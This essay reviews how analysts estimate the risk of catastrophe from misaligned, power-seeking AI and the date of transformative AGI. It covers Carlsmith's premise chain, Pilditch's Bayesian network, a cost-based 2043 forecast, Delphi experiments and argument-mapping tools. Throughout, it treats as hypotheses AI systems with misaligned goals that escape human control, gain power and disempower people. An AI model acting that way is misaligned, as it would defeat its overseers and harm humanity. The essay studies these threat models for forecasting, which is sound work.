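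The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns the probability that the number of other civilisations is less than one. More uncertainty about that number puts more probability at the lower end of its distribution. The question about AI is itself about a probability, so only the mean matters for a bet or an expected loss.

This reply leaves out the correlation between one person's answers. By the same formula, if the covariance is positive, the mean of the product is higher than the product of the means, as it is for Carlsmith's reviewers (11.2 per cent against 5.6). Random mixing hides this difference. Froolow recognised the weakness, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and gave the example that if scanning and copying a human brain is the best route to AGI, alignment may also be easy.

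Some of the essay's advice is still sound despite the criticism. If experts' estimates range from almost nothing to more than half, it is very valuable to find out which are right, and Froolow recommended spending much more on this. The essay's top priority for investigation is whether people could contain an AI that misbehaves. Self-described experts put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 76 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for all respondents. Froolow thought this explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. On a log scale it explains about 62 per cent, and much of the rest comes from different estimates of whether people would deliberately give an AI catastrophic tasks.

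### Many steps to catastrophe, or many steps to survival

Several reviewers objected that dividing the argument into six steps itself lowered the estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 1, so each added step lowers the product, even if the step is nearly certain. One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noted that ten superfluous conditions at 99 per cent each would reduce the total by about a tenth. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, reviewers have to picture a world where AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage despite warnings, and they may instead give a probability that fits a less dangerous world.

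Two reviewers' numbers fit this complaint. Garfinkel's answers multiply to 0.4 per cent, which surprised him because he had expected something closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the overall risk at 65 per cent. Garfinkel thought that splitting the argument into many steps might have biased his total downwards, even if the argument really has that many, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. Neither case proves a bias, since a person's overall hunch may be less reliable than the product of their answers.

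Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem by restating the argument in other forms. In one version he used three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. In another, he phrased every premise as a claim that things would go well. The results agreed with his original estimate, but this is weak evidence because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and had got used to thinking in six steps. He also pointed out that merging steps can hide how many things have to happen.

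A deeper objection is that Carlsmith's chain treats the failure of any one premise as survival, so it counts every route to catastrophe that it omits as safe. Soares (2022), writing as So8res in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that most possible outcomes are ruinous, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. On his view, many groups will be able to build dangerous AI, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, someone would have to build an aligned system and then use it quickly enough to stop everyone else. If survival required six such successes, each with a probability of 90 per cent, its probability would be only 53 per cent.

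*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* places Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on the other side of this question. On this view, humanity has never dealt with an earlier threat by first securing a complete path to safety, and requiring one for AI rules out muddling through, where people notice problems as they arise and respond in ways nobody has listed. A model that requires every listed condition to hold for safety counts these futures as catastrophes.

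If the probabilities are fixed, restating each of Carlsmith's premises as its negation and subtracting its probability from 1 gives the same 5 per cent. But in a model where survival needs many steps, adding uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the apparent risk, whereas in Carlsmith's model it lowers the median risk. Since the direction of the effect depends on how the question is phrased, it can't be evidence about AI.

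Soares and Karnofsky therefore disagree about the world, and in particular about what happens if nobody does anything special. Asking for the probabilities that both kinds of chain leave out could put numbers on their disagreement. If there were still a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by some other route whenever one of Carlsmith's premises failed, his total would rise from 5 to about 10 per cent. The MTAIR team thought it right to be uncertain about the framing and suggested building a model of each kind to compare them, but had so far built only Carlsmith's.

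The workshop's participants thought Carlsmith's version leans towards optimism and that switching to the pessimistic version would be no better. They also found some of the premises hard to apply. An AI that gains power legally, because people hand it more and more responsibility, might never cause $1 trillion of damage on the way. Premise 3 can be true in a world where careful developers have aligned systems that help with defence and reckless developers do not. Someone estimating premise 4 therefore has to estimate it for both that world and one where every system is misaligned, then combine the answers. Several participants wanted to split premise 3 into the chance that people build misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones.

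### Asking about evidence instead of probability

Lohn (2026) questions the use of a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, which probability handles less well than randomness.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Belief, his term for how strongly the evidence supports a star, is 1/6 because only one of the six sides definitely has one. Plausibility is 4/6 because only two sides are known to be blank, so the other four could have stars. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. If all six sides were visible, the three numbers would be the same.

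An expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

This allows two experts to disagree in a way that a single number conceals. In an earlier study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25, a 250-fold difference. The two groups could still have the same Belief:

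| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

In that case, the groups would agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it, so more arguments for danger would not address their disagreement. Lohn offers these figures only as a mathematical possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest that they did differ about the case for catastrophe. The concerned group cited extinctions caused by more intelligent species, while the sceptics cited how slowly large changes tend to happen.

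The 250-fold gap also depends on the rule for turning evidence into a probability. If both groups split their ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe would be 25 per cent and the concerned group's would be 50 per cent. Experts who share the same evidence but use different rules would seem to disagree about AI, although they differ only in how they express ignorance.

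Combining several experts' judgements requires further choices. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent. If both assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn concedes that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts may estimate these quantities less accurately because they have had less practice with them.

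He advises still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. Carlsmith's reviewers gave one number for each premise, and readers cannot tell from these how they would have answered the other two questions. Thorstad's 0.1 per cent for premise 3 could reflect strong evidence that alignment will not be much harder, or merely a lack of evidence that it will be.

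## Pilditch's Bayesian network, and whether breaking a forecast into parts helps

Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, objected that a chain like Carlsmith's hides how the premises depend on one another, and built a full Bayesian network of much the same risk. He submitted the paper to the Future Fund, a grant-maker then offering prizes for work on AI risk. He described himself as an expert on modelling complex inferences, not on AI. He took numbers from Carlsmith and other published work where he could, and used plausible placeholders for the rest.

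### Means, motive and opportunity

The structure comes partly from models of evidence in criminal trials. To cause an existential catastrophe, a misaligned AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (a way around human control) and the means (enough power). Someone also has to build it, and people need an incentive to build and deploy it. These five claims are the parents of the final node, catastrophe. Five further claims have no parents. Their probabilities for 2070 are:

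- Feasibility: the computing power and money for AGI are available (65 per cent).
- Design: someone has a workable design for an AGI that can plan and understands its strategic situation (65 per cent).
- Opacity: the people deploying the AGI cannot recognise its dangerous features (50 per cent).
- Blindness: they do not understand the surrounding system, such as an army's or a company's network, well enough to notice misuse (40 per cent).
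- Susceptibility: that system gives an AGI the levers it would need to cause a catastrophe (20 per cent).

Without a design, the AGI can have neither misaligned goals nor a way around control. With a design, each has a probability of 80 per cent if the deployers are blind and 60 per cent if they are not. The AGI has enough power if there is a design and the system is susceptible. It can be built only if it is feasible and there is a design, and the probability that it is built is then 95 per cent with an incentive and 50 per cent without one. If the AGI exists and has the motive, the opportunity and the means, the probability of catastrophe is 95 per cent when people want to deploy it and 10 per cent when they do not. The 10 per cent allows for accidents, deception and malicious users.

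The incentive node has four parents, so its probability table has 16 rows. If the dangerous features are opaque, the probability of an incentive is always 80 per cent, Carlsmith's figure. If the deployers can see that the AGI has misaligned goals and can escape control, the probability falls to 1 per cent. Catastrophe requires misaligned goals, escape and power together. Only two of the 16 rows describe that situation, so the other 14 have no effect on the risk of catastrophe.

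Pilditch ran the network separately for each year, 10,000 times per year, drawing the numbers from distributions instead of fixing them. For 2070, each of the five inputs had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The average risk of catastrophe was 1.68 per cent by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and 6.53 per cent by 2100. Assuming someone has built AGI, the average risk by 2070 was 5.32 per cent.

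According to a footnote, another recent analysis reached a very similar estimate, probably the 1.6 per cent in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The agreement is a coincidence, because that figure assumes that AGI exists, and the network's estimate under the same assumption is 5.32 per cent.

### What the dependencies change

Pilditch illustrates the danger of leaving out a dependency with an example. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI is feasible, and an 80 per cent chance that people build it if it is. The chance that they build it is then 24 per cent. He then adds a 60 per cent chance that people have an incentive to build it, and assumes that the chance they build a feasible AGI is 90 per cent with the incentive and 5 per cent without it. The answer falls to about 17 per cent, and he calls the earlier figure a systematic overestimate.

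But the two calculations start from different beliefs. The new numbers imply a 56 per cent probability (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) that people would build a feasible AGI, rather than 80 per cent. Putting 56 per cent into the short chain also gives 17 per cent, so the different results don't reveal an error in the arithmetic. The example shows that people may change an estimate once they think about what it depends on.

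His full network makes a better case than the small example. At the central values for 2070, its overall probabilities are 44 per cent for misaligned goals, 44 for escape from control, 13 for power, 32 for a completed AGI and 66 for an incentive. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a risk of 0.5 per cent, while the network gives 1.6 (the published 1.68 is the average of the simulated runs). Ignoring the dependencies understates the risk by a factor of three here, whereas in the small example it gave the higher figure.

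Most of the difference comes from the design. Misaligned goals, escape, power and construction all require a design, so multiplying their separate probabilities counts the chance of having no design four times instead of once. This alone makes the result 3.6 times smaller. The incentive has the opposite effect, because it is weakest where the AGI is most dangerous. People who can see the danger hold back, so the incentive's probability there is about 40 per cent instead of 66. If Pilditch had used Carlsmith's 80 per cent for the incentive throughout, the risk would have been 2.9 per cent.

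A chain can still give the right answer if its numbers really are conditional. For this network it would be

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.016

The first three factors are feasibility, design and susceptibility. The fourth is the chance of both misaligned goals and escape, given a design. The last combines incentive, construction and catastrophe, given everything before it. Few people could come up with the last factor's value of 0.395 offhand, but they can use the network to derive it from smaller judgements.

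Pilditch also claimed that a poor structure leads people to focus on the wrong uncertainties. He left sensitivity analysis for later work and did not rank the nodes, but his tables allow a simple test. The last two columns show how the risk changes when one input rises by a standard deviation.

| Input | Nodes it feeds | Risk in the network | Risk if nodes are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
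| Feasibility | 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Design | 4 | × 1.2 | × 2.1 |
| Opacity | 1 | × 1.2 | × 1.1 |
| Blindness | 2 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| Susceptibility | 1 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |

Someone who ignored the dependencies would conclude that design matters most and would study that. In the network, design matters no more than feasibility, and susceptibility matters far more than either. This supports the claim about misdirected attention. It also shows the limits of Pilditch's rule of thumb that an assumption with several children tends to have more influence, other things being equal, since susceptibility has only one child.

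By a rough calculation, uncertainty about susceptibility produces about 70 per cent of the variance in the final result. Pilditch had little basis for the value he gave it, and strongly recommended more research into it. Susceptibility's position as the largest source of variance also depends on his decision to give all five inputs the same standard deviation of 14 points, which is a large change to a probability of 20 per cent but a modest one to a probability of 65 per cent.

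None of this shows where experts disagree, because one person filled in all the tables. The widths of the distributions are also Pilditch's assumptions, not measurements of expert opinion. The probabilities that Carlsmith's ten reviewers gave for advanced AI being feasible by 2070 had a standard deviation of 26 points, nearly twice what Pilditch assumed.

### The network's timeline

Besides the probability of catastrophe, the network gives a probability of AGI of 5.6 per cent by 2043, 32 per cent by 2070 and 58 per cent by 2100. These figures are weak evidence about timelines. For most inputs, Pilditch chose or borrowed a value for 2070 and assumed a straight line leading to it, so the 2043 figure mainly reflects that assumption.

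The 2070 figure has a hidden dependency of the kind Pilditch warns about. The network gives feasibility and design a probability of 65 per cent each, with no arrow between them, so the chance of having both is only 42 per cent. But Carlsmith's 65 per cent was the chance that systems able to plan and understand their situation would be both possible and affordable, which covers much of what the two nodes describe. If 65 per cent is right for the pair, the chance of AGI by 2070 rises from 32 to about 50 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent.

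In a revised version for another competition in 2023, Pilditch wrote that several inputs, especially feasibility, had probably risen since the release of new GPT models. He kept only the question that assumes AGI has been built. Feasibility and design then cancel out, so two people who disagree only about those inputs get the same answer.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for the same 2023 competition. They used a chain to forecast a date. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. This standard is more demanding than changing society as much as the industrial revolution did.

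The last column shows what the total would be if a step were certain and the other nine stayed the same.

| Step, conditional on the earlier ones | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than humans do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in quantity | 60% | 0.7% |
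| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 0.9% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |
| All ten | 0.4% | |

The least likely step is about cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. On the best chips of 2023, that much computation would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. The cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They thought cheaper computation might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain.

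A clear crux in this step is how much computation the brain does. Cotra's report on AI timelines estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the computing price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, running an AI at that rate would have cost about $2.50 an hour, already well below their limit. They argued that Cotra had treated neurons as far too simple and had counted only the moments when they fire, although a neuron also computes when the result is that it doesn't fire.

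The step about learning depends on the 2043 deadline. People take 20 to 30 years to master many jobs, partly because each attempt builds on the last. Faster computers would not remove that delay, since an apprentice chef, for example, has to taste one soufflé before improving the next. An AI that learned only as people do would miss the deadline even if it started now. The paper considers realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many copies of an AI that share what they learn, but judges it more likely than not that none of these will work widely enough in time.

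### Objections to the chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. To reach even 10 per cent, the lowest estimate among the competition's judges, the steps would have to average 79 per cent each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also anticipated the objection that the chain might omit alternative routes. They replied that the steps do not assume any particular algorithm. They did assume that the AI will run on conventional semiconductor chips, and defended that assumption at length. They also expected the objection that they had used unconditional probabilities where conditional ones were needed. They had tried to avoid this, for example by assuming that chip factories and power plants would be built much faster in a world on course for transformative AGI.

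These replies don't resolve the difficulty that one belief can affect many steps, which Pilditch's network makes easier to see. The paper is pessimistic about AI rapidly speeding up technical progress, and someone who disagreed might raise the probabilities for learning, cost, robots and production together. With those four at 80 per cent each and everything else unchanged, the total would be 9 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. In the table, this would look like four disagreements, but in a network "AI greatly speeds up research" could be a single node with an arrow to each of the four steps.

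Most of the steps cannot be settled yet because the deadline is still far off, but the evidence behind the first one is now dated. The paper cites four tasks that AI had failed to master by 2023: walking, driving, radiology and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later, American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology, but radiologists were in short supply worldwide. The paper also lists dozens of forecasts about driving, most of which had proved too optimistic.

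Waymo has since expanded its paid driverless taxi service to several American cities, while General Motors has closed its rival, Cruise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that commercial success for self-driving cars within the decade would not surprise them. Language models can now do long programming tasks that were beyond GPT-4. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to learn programming quickly, because a computer can run a program and check the result easily. Progress in programming is weaker evidence about jobs in which every attempt is slow and expensive.

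The table shows that raising the probability of one step increases the total only slightly. If the algorithms step were certain, the total would rise to 0.7 per cent. If the learning step were also certain, it would rise to 1.7 per cent, and if the cost step were certain too, to 10 per cent. These figures assume that the other estimates stay the same, which is doubtful, since AI that good would also change the prospects for robots, investment and regulation.

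### Narrow questions or direct ones

A long chain of steps may bias people towards low overall estimates, as Carlsmith's reviewers suspected. The wider issue of whether breaking up a question improves the answer came up in a 2026 online discussion of a proposal to quantify AI risk. The group behind the proposal had built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For one of them, it asked nine cybersecurity experts narrow questions, such as how likely a certain kind of attacker would be to complete one stage of an attack with an AI of a given ability.

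One commenter expected better estimates from simply describing the AI to the experts and asking how much damage it would do in a year. Experts can then consider effects the model omits, such as more attacks if they become very profitable and more spending on protection if losses mount.

One of the proposal's authors replied that the experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about and were much easier to bring to a consensus on them. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or interpret the question differently. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from. The author supported the use of detailed questions by citing a textbook that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996, but admitted that the results might not apply here. It was also unclear whether better individual answers would produce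 a better combined forecast, since the model treated its inputs as independent.

The commenter thought easy consensus was a poor argument, because experts who agree about every narrow fact and still disagree about the overall forecast must disagree about how the facts fit together. The organisers' model imposes one structure on everyone, so it hides that disagreement.

This objection is hard to answer for anyone trying to locate disagreements, but it is also a reason to ask experts about both the parts and the total. If they agreed on the parts but disagreed on the total, that would point to the model's structure as the source of the disagreement. The author hoped to use direct estimates of the total to check the detailed model and find where it was unrealistic, but the group had not done so because experts' time was scarce and expensive. Neither side had data comparing the accuracy of the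 two methods.

### Experiments with BARD

Some controlled evidence comes from BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi). Nicholson and Korb (2020) describe it as a web system that lets small groups of beginners build Bayesian networks. In a Delphi procedure, people answer anonymously, see what others have said, and revise. BARD's users do this while choosing the variables, drawing the arrows between them, filling in the probability tables and writing a report. The developers built it for a US intelligence programme to improve analysts' reasoning.

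Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) tested a version for individuals in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*. One co-author, Toby Pilditch, is apparently the author of the AI risk network. They gave 59 people three difficult problems about uncertain evidence. 29 people used the software after up to three and a half hours of training, and the other 30 wrote in a blank document after up to an hour and a half of general training in probability.

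In the main test of the full system, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020, *Individuals vs. BARD*) randomly assigned 256 people to work either in teams using BARD or alone with Google's office software. The 25 teams of six to nine members and 58 individuals worked on three problems over five weeks. The researchers also taught the individuals pen-and-paper methods that were sufficient to solve the problems. About half the participants in each condition dropped out.

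Both experiments measure effect size with Glass' Δ, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the group without BARD. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Comparison | Score with BARD | Score without | Glass' Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, whole report | 48% | 32% | 0.85 |
| Individuals, explicit questions only | 48% | 20% | 1.62 |
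| Teams with BARD against individuals without it | 41% | 17% | 1.4–2.2 |

The teams' advantage cannot be credited to Bayesian networks alone. The teams also had more people, different training and a report template, and Korb and colleagues did not test any groups without BARD. The experiment on individuals removes the effect of teamwork but not the difference in training. In a third experiment, which Korb and colleagues summarise, people improved the structure of their networks after seeing structures that supposedly came from other group members. The effect was between 0.5 and 1.3.

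These results do support part of Pilditch's case. One of the problems in both experiments required people to combine evidence from sources that were not independent, which people find hard, and BARD's users did better on it. In Pilditch's network, the same kind of mistake lowers a probability of 1.6 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator because it works out what people's beliefs imply, whether or not those beliefs are true.

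The problems in the team experiment had correct answers and gave participants the probabilities they needed. The experiment therefore shows that BARD can help people combine given probabilities, but it didn't test whether BARD helps them estimate probabilities well. Korb and colleagues list estimation first among the things still to test. Such a test could use questions that resolve within a year or two, and compare forecasters who answer directly with forecasters who build a network first. Even that would be only indirect evidence about a catastrophe with no precedent. If one expert puts susceptibility at 5 per cent and another at 50, Pilditch's network correctly calculates risks of 0.4 and 3.9 per cent, but the BARD experiments don't help to decide which expert is closer to the truth.

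## Argument-mapping software and the AI debate

Pilditch had to fill in dozens of probabilities to build his network, and anyone who wants to dispute it has to supply probabilities too. An argument map is easier to contribute to, because a critic who thinks a conclusion doesn't follow can add a box explaining why without estimating any probabilities. Much of the AI debate consists of arguments that nobody can test yet, so enthusiasts have often proposed mapping it.

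### How the tools work

The simplest tools draw a debate as a tree. On Kialo, a website that Errikos Pitsos launched in 2017, users list pros and cons beneath a thesis, and each of these can have its own pros and cons. A debate may contain hundreds of arguments. The links mean only "for" or "against", so the tree has no natural way to show, for example, that two claims rest on the same study.

Argdown is a notation for typing an argument map as plain text, which a program then turns into a diagram. Names of claims go in square brackets and names of arguments go in angle brackets. An indented line that starts with a plus sign supports the line above it, and one that starts with a minus sign opposes it. Plain text is easy for other programs to process, and the AMTAIR project later used Argdown as a step towards building Bayesian networks automatically.

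Debate Map, an open-source website, makes users build each argument out of explicit premises. Users rate how likely each claim is to be true and, separately, how relevant each argument is to the claim it supports or opposes. They can also define a term once and have the definition appear wherever the term is used. MTAIR also separated truth from relevance, but its likelihood ratios would let a reader calculate how far to move a forecast, which is not possible with a relevance rating of 80 per cent.

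The Society Library, a non-profit that maps public controversies, uses more than 20 kinds of link. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, its founder Jamie Joyce lists "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable" among them. Links like these let a program trace which claims depend on which others. One advocate of richer maps found an arguably flawed study of prediction markets that 50 to 100 later studies had cited, some as the basis for their own experiments. If a map recorded which studies relied on which others, marking the first study as doubtful would flag all the claims that depend on it. Several AI timeline forecasts rely on estimates of how much computation a brain performs, so a map of the timelines debate could use the same feature.

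### The brain-computation argument

In an online discussion of such tools, David Manheim, one of MTAIR's leaders, sketched a small part of the timeline debate. Here it is in Argdown, with a main claim added at the top because the sketch had none:

```
[Soon]: Human-level AI will arrive within ten years.
  + <Brain>: By analogy with the brain, we already have
    enough computing power to run an AI.
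    - <Evolution>: Training an AI is more like evolving
      a brain than running one.
  - <Thirty years>: The computing power needed to repeat
    evolution is 30 years away.
    - <Shortcut>: Optimising directly for what we want
      is more efficient than evolution.
      - <Unclear goal>: We don't know exactly what we
        are optimising for.
      + <Vision>: We still manage to build things like
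        computer vision.
```

This is roughly the dispute over whether to use MTAIR's human lifetime anchor or its evolutionary anchor. The map separates two kinds of optimist, those who reject Evolution and those who accept it but rely on Shortcut. A new estimate of how much computation evolution used should matter only to the second kind. The map also shows a premise that Manheim didn't state, since Thirty years counts against an early date only if Evolution is true.

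Getting a verdict from the map is harder. A common rule in formal argumentation is that an argument stands if all the objections to it have fallen, and falls if at least one objection stands. Nothing opposes Unclear goal, so it stands. Shortcut therefore falls, Thirty years stands, and Soon falls. But Vision could just as well be an objection to Unclear goal as a reason for Shortcut. If we draw it as an objection, Unclear goal falls, Shortcut stands, Thirty years falls, and Soon stands. Moving one arrow reverses the verdict, although no sensible forecast would depend on where the computer vision example goes.

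*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a small public map of the debate about the singularity, has the same problem with a more important question. It maps an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, including the "amplification premise", which holds that AI somewhat more intelligent than people will lead to AI far more intelligent than people. This premise is close to MTAIR's question about how hard it is to improve AI near the human level.

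At first, the premise and the objections to it attack each other on equal terms, so the evaluation gives two acceptable positions, one with the premise and one with the objections. Chalmers answers the objections. He answers the one about diminishing returns, for instance, with the thesis that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Once his answers are in the map, only the position with the premise is acceptable. A critic can then object to that thesis with the "complexity brake", the idea that intelligence gets harder to understand the further research goes, and the premise is no longer acceptable. If Chalmers replied that the brake is just another appeal to diminishing returns, his reply and the brake would attack each other, and the map would again allow both positions. The result depends on how much of the exchange the mapper has included,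 and someone has to examine the opposing arguments themselves to resolve the tie.

Neither map contains the sizes of the effects. In Manheim's example, suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years and that nothing else matters. "Thirty years away" then means 12 doublings, or a shortfall by a factor of about 4,000. If optimising directly takes k times less computation than evolution did, the wait becomes

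years = 30 − 2.5 × log₂ k

| Saving from optimising directly | Wait for enough computing power |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| 10-fold | 22 years |
| 100-fold | 13 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5 years |

Two people could accept every box and link in the map, including the link showing that direct optimisation reduces the computing power needed, and still disagree by 17 years about when enough will be available, because one expects a 10-fold reduction and the other a 1,000-fold reduction. The map also looks the same whether someone is 95 or 60 per cent sure of Evolution, although the person who is 60 per cent sure should take much more seriously the chance that computing power is already sufficient.

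Manheim wanted a model to record what each argument implies for timelines as well as how strong it is. His example was an argument that progress will be 50 per cent faster, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which would cut a 30-year wait to about 20. The mapping program under discussion could label links in many ways but could not simulate such quantities. Analytica could simulate them but was poor at representing conflicting models. Manheim thought it might be best to use different tools for different parts of the debate.

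### Public maps of the AI debate

The most ambitious map of a debate about AI is a set of seven paper posters, each three feet by four, that Robert Horn published in 1999 on whether computers can think. They cover more than 800 arguments by over 300 thinkers, according to DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*. A lecture on the mapping of this debate, published in Rozenberg Quarterly, describes the argument Alan Turing started as still unsettled after 48 years, in almost 300 journals and books. Horn's posters are about whether machines could think at all, so they offer little help with when AI will match people or how dangerous it will be.

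On those two questions, nobody seems to have finished a public map of similar quality with argument-mapping software. The Society Library began a map of AI safety in 2023 and asked experts to suggest papers and positions (*Society Library seeking contributions for canonical AI Safety debate map*, Filmer, 2023), but it is unclear whether it finished the map. *A rhetorical analysis of the public debate around AI Safety* is unfinished and collects arguments under a short list of claims. The first is that artificial superintelligence will be created "soon", which someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both accept. *Arguments Map*, a 2026 project to help people work out where they stand on AI risk, was still in its maker's notes. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches similar claims in different writers' arguments. It helps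 with vocabulary but doesn't show which claims support or oppose one another.

One public argument tree, *Artificial intelligence poses an existential risk to humanity*, has a branch on timelines. The tree has at least 90 entries, nearly all labeled "Objection". Its top-level claims include that a superintelligence would treat humans as obstacles, that self-improving AI would leave no time to intervene, that nobody can contain software once it is public, and that international governance is too slow. An entry about benchmark results up to 2024 suggests that the tree dates from 2024 or later. The number of people who use it does not seem to be public.

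The timeline branch starts from the claim that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, which makes an abrupt breakthrough to AGI likely and leaves too little time for safeguards. This combines three claims, and the objections address different ones. One objection is that language models have mostly become better at statistical correlation. Another is that the microchip and the internet took decades of gradual improvement. A third is that governments can act in time, with the European Union's AI Act cited as evidence. People who raise these objections may have very different timelines, and someone who cites the AI Act may even expect AGI next year. A map meant to locate disagreement would need a separate box for each claim.

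The branch has 16 entries below its main claim, none with a date or probability for AGI. The long trend of improving AI appears twice in slightly different words, and the AI Act appears under three of the top-level claims.

### Alexander against Joyce

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger and grantmaker Scott Alexander explains why he always rejects the many applications he receives to build argument-mapping tools. His main complaint is that real arguments rarely have the structure that the maps require. For example, showing that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy does not show that they were bad. That also depends on the size of the economic harm, any other harms, the benefits, the exact policy, and how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Someone who opposes lockdowns on civil rights grounds may reject the whole calculation. Alexander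 concedes that adding more boxes helps a little, but he thinks a conclusion such as "this lockdown is a bad idea" should come with a probability. He also worries that the diagrams train people to pick out one link and shout that it is a fallacy.

He thinks false facts and fallacies seldom explain a disagreement, and gives the example of a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on the theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theoretical arguments and assume that things rarely change very quickly.

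Joyce replied that Alexander was judging maps by their crudest examples, and that a map should contain the many questions raised by a claim like "lockdowns hurt the economy", each with its own evidence and counterarguments. (Joyce had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrite the reply in Alexander's style for fun.) The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. Joyce added that the software can express probabilities, and that people could use the map as an input to their own Bayesian models.

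That answers the objection that maps are too simple, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. If every item on the Diablo Canyon map were a yes/no claim with two yes/no parents, each expert would have to give four probabilities per item, or more than 23,000 in all. At a minute each, this would take about 390 hours, and comparing two experts would take twice that. A "makes less probable" link avoids this work only because it doesn't specify how much less probable.

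The two pieces agree more about how disagreements work than their titles suggest. Joyce accepts that people often disagree about frames instead of facts, and that the crux of a real debate is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence. The reply defends maps as a reference work for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote on a measure tomorrow and hasn't read the research. A map can serve such readers well without identifying the claim on which two experts disagree.

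The disagreement on Alexander's panel would be especially easy to miss in a map. A box stating that theoretical arguments about unprecedented events are unreliable would be one among hundreds, even though it bears on every theoretical argument in the map. The 2023 Analytica model at least gave this disagreement its own number, the weight on the inside view relative to the outside views. If the panel was right, that weight might explain more of the dispute than any single premise.

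### Why few people use the tools

A 2009 survey of the academic literature listed 50 argument-mapping tools, and Joyce has counted about 168 projects that try to structure or improve debate. Users mostly complain about the effort. Debate Map requires explicit premises, which casual visitors need some time to learn, and one user of another program, Argunet, had trouble working out how to move the boxes. Someone who had considered starting a mapping system concluded that using it would be like learning a new language, with a lot of work before any benefit.

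The same person thought that existing systems had repeatedly suffered from a lack of good content. The two problems make each other worse, because few people will learn a tool whose maps are empty, and the maps stay empty until more people learn it. Argüman, a free platform that developers in Turkey began in 2014, was offline by 2023. A narrow topic might attract enough users to fill a map, though it would also make the project less exciting to build.

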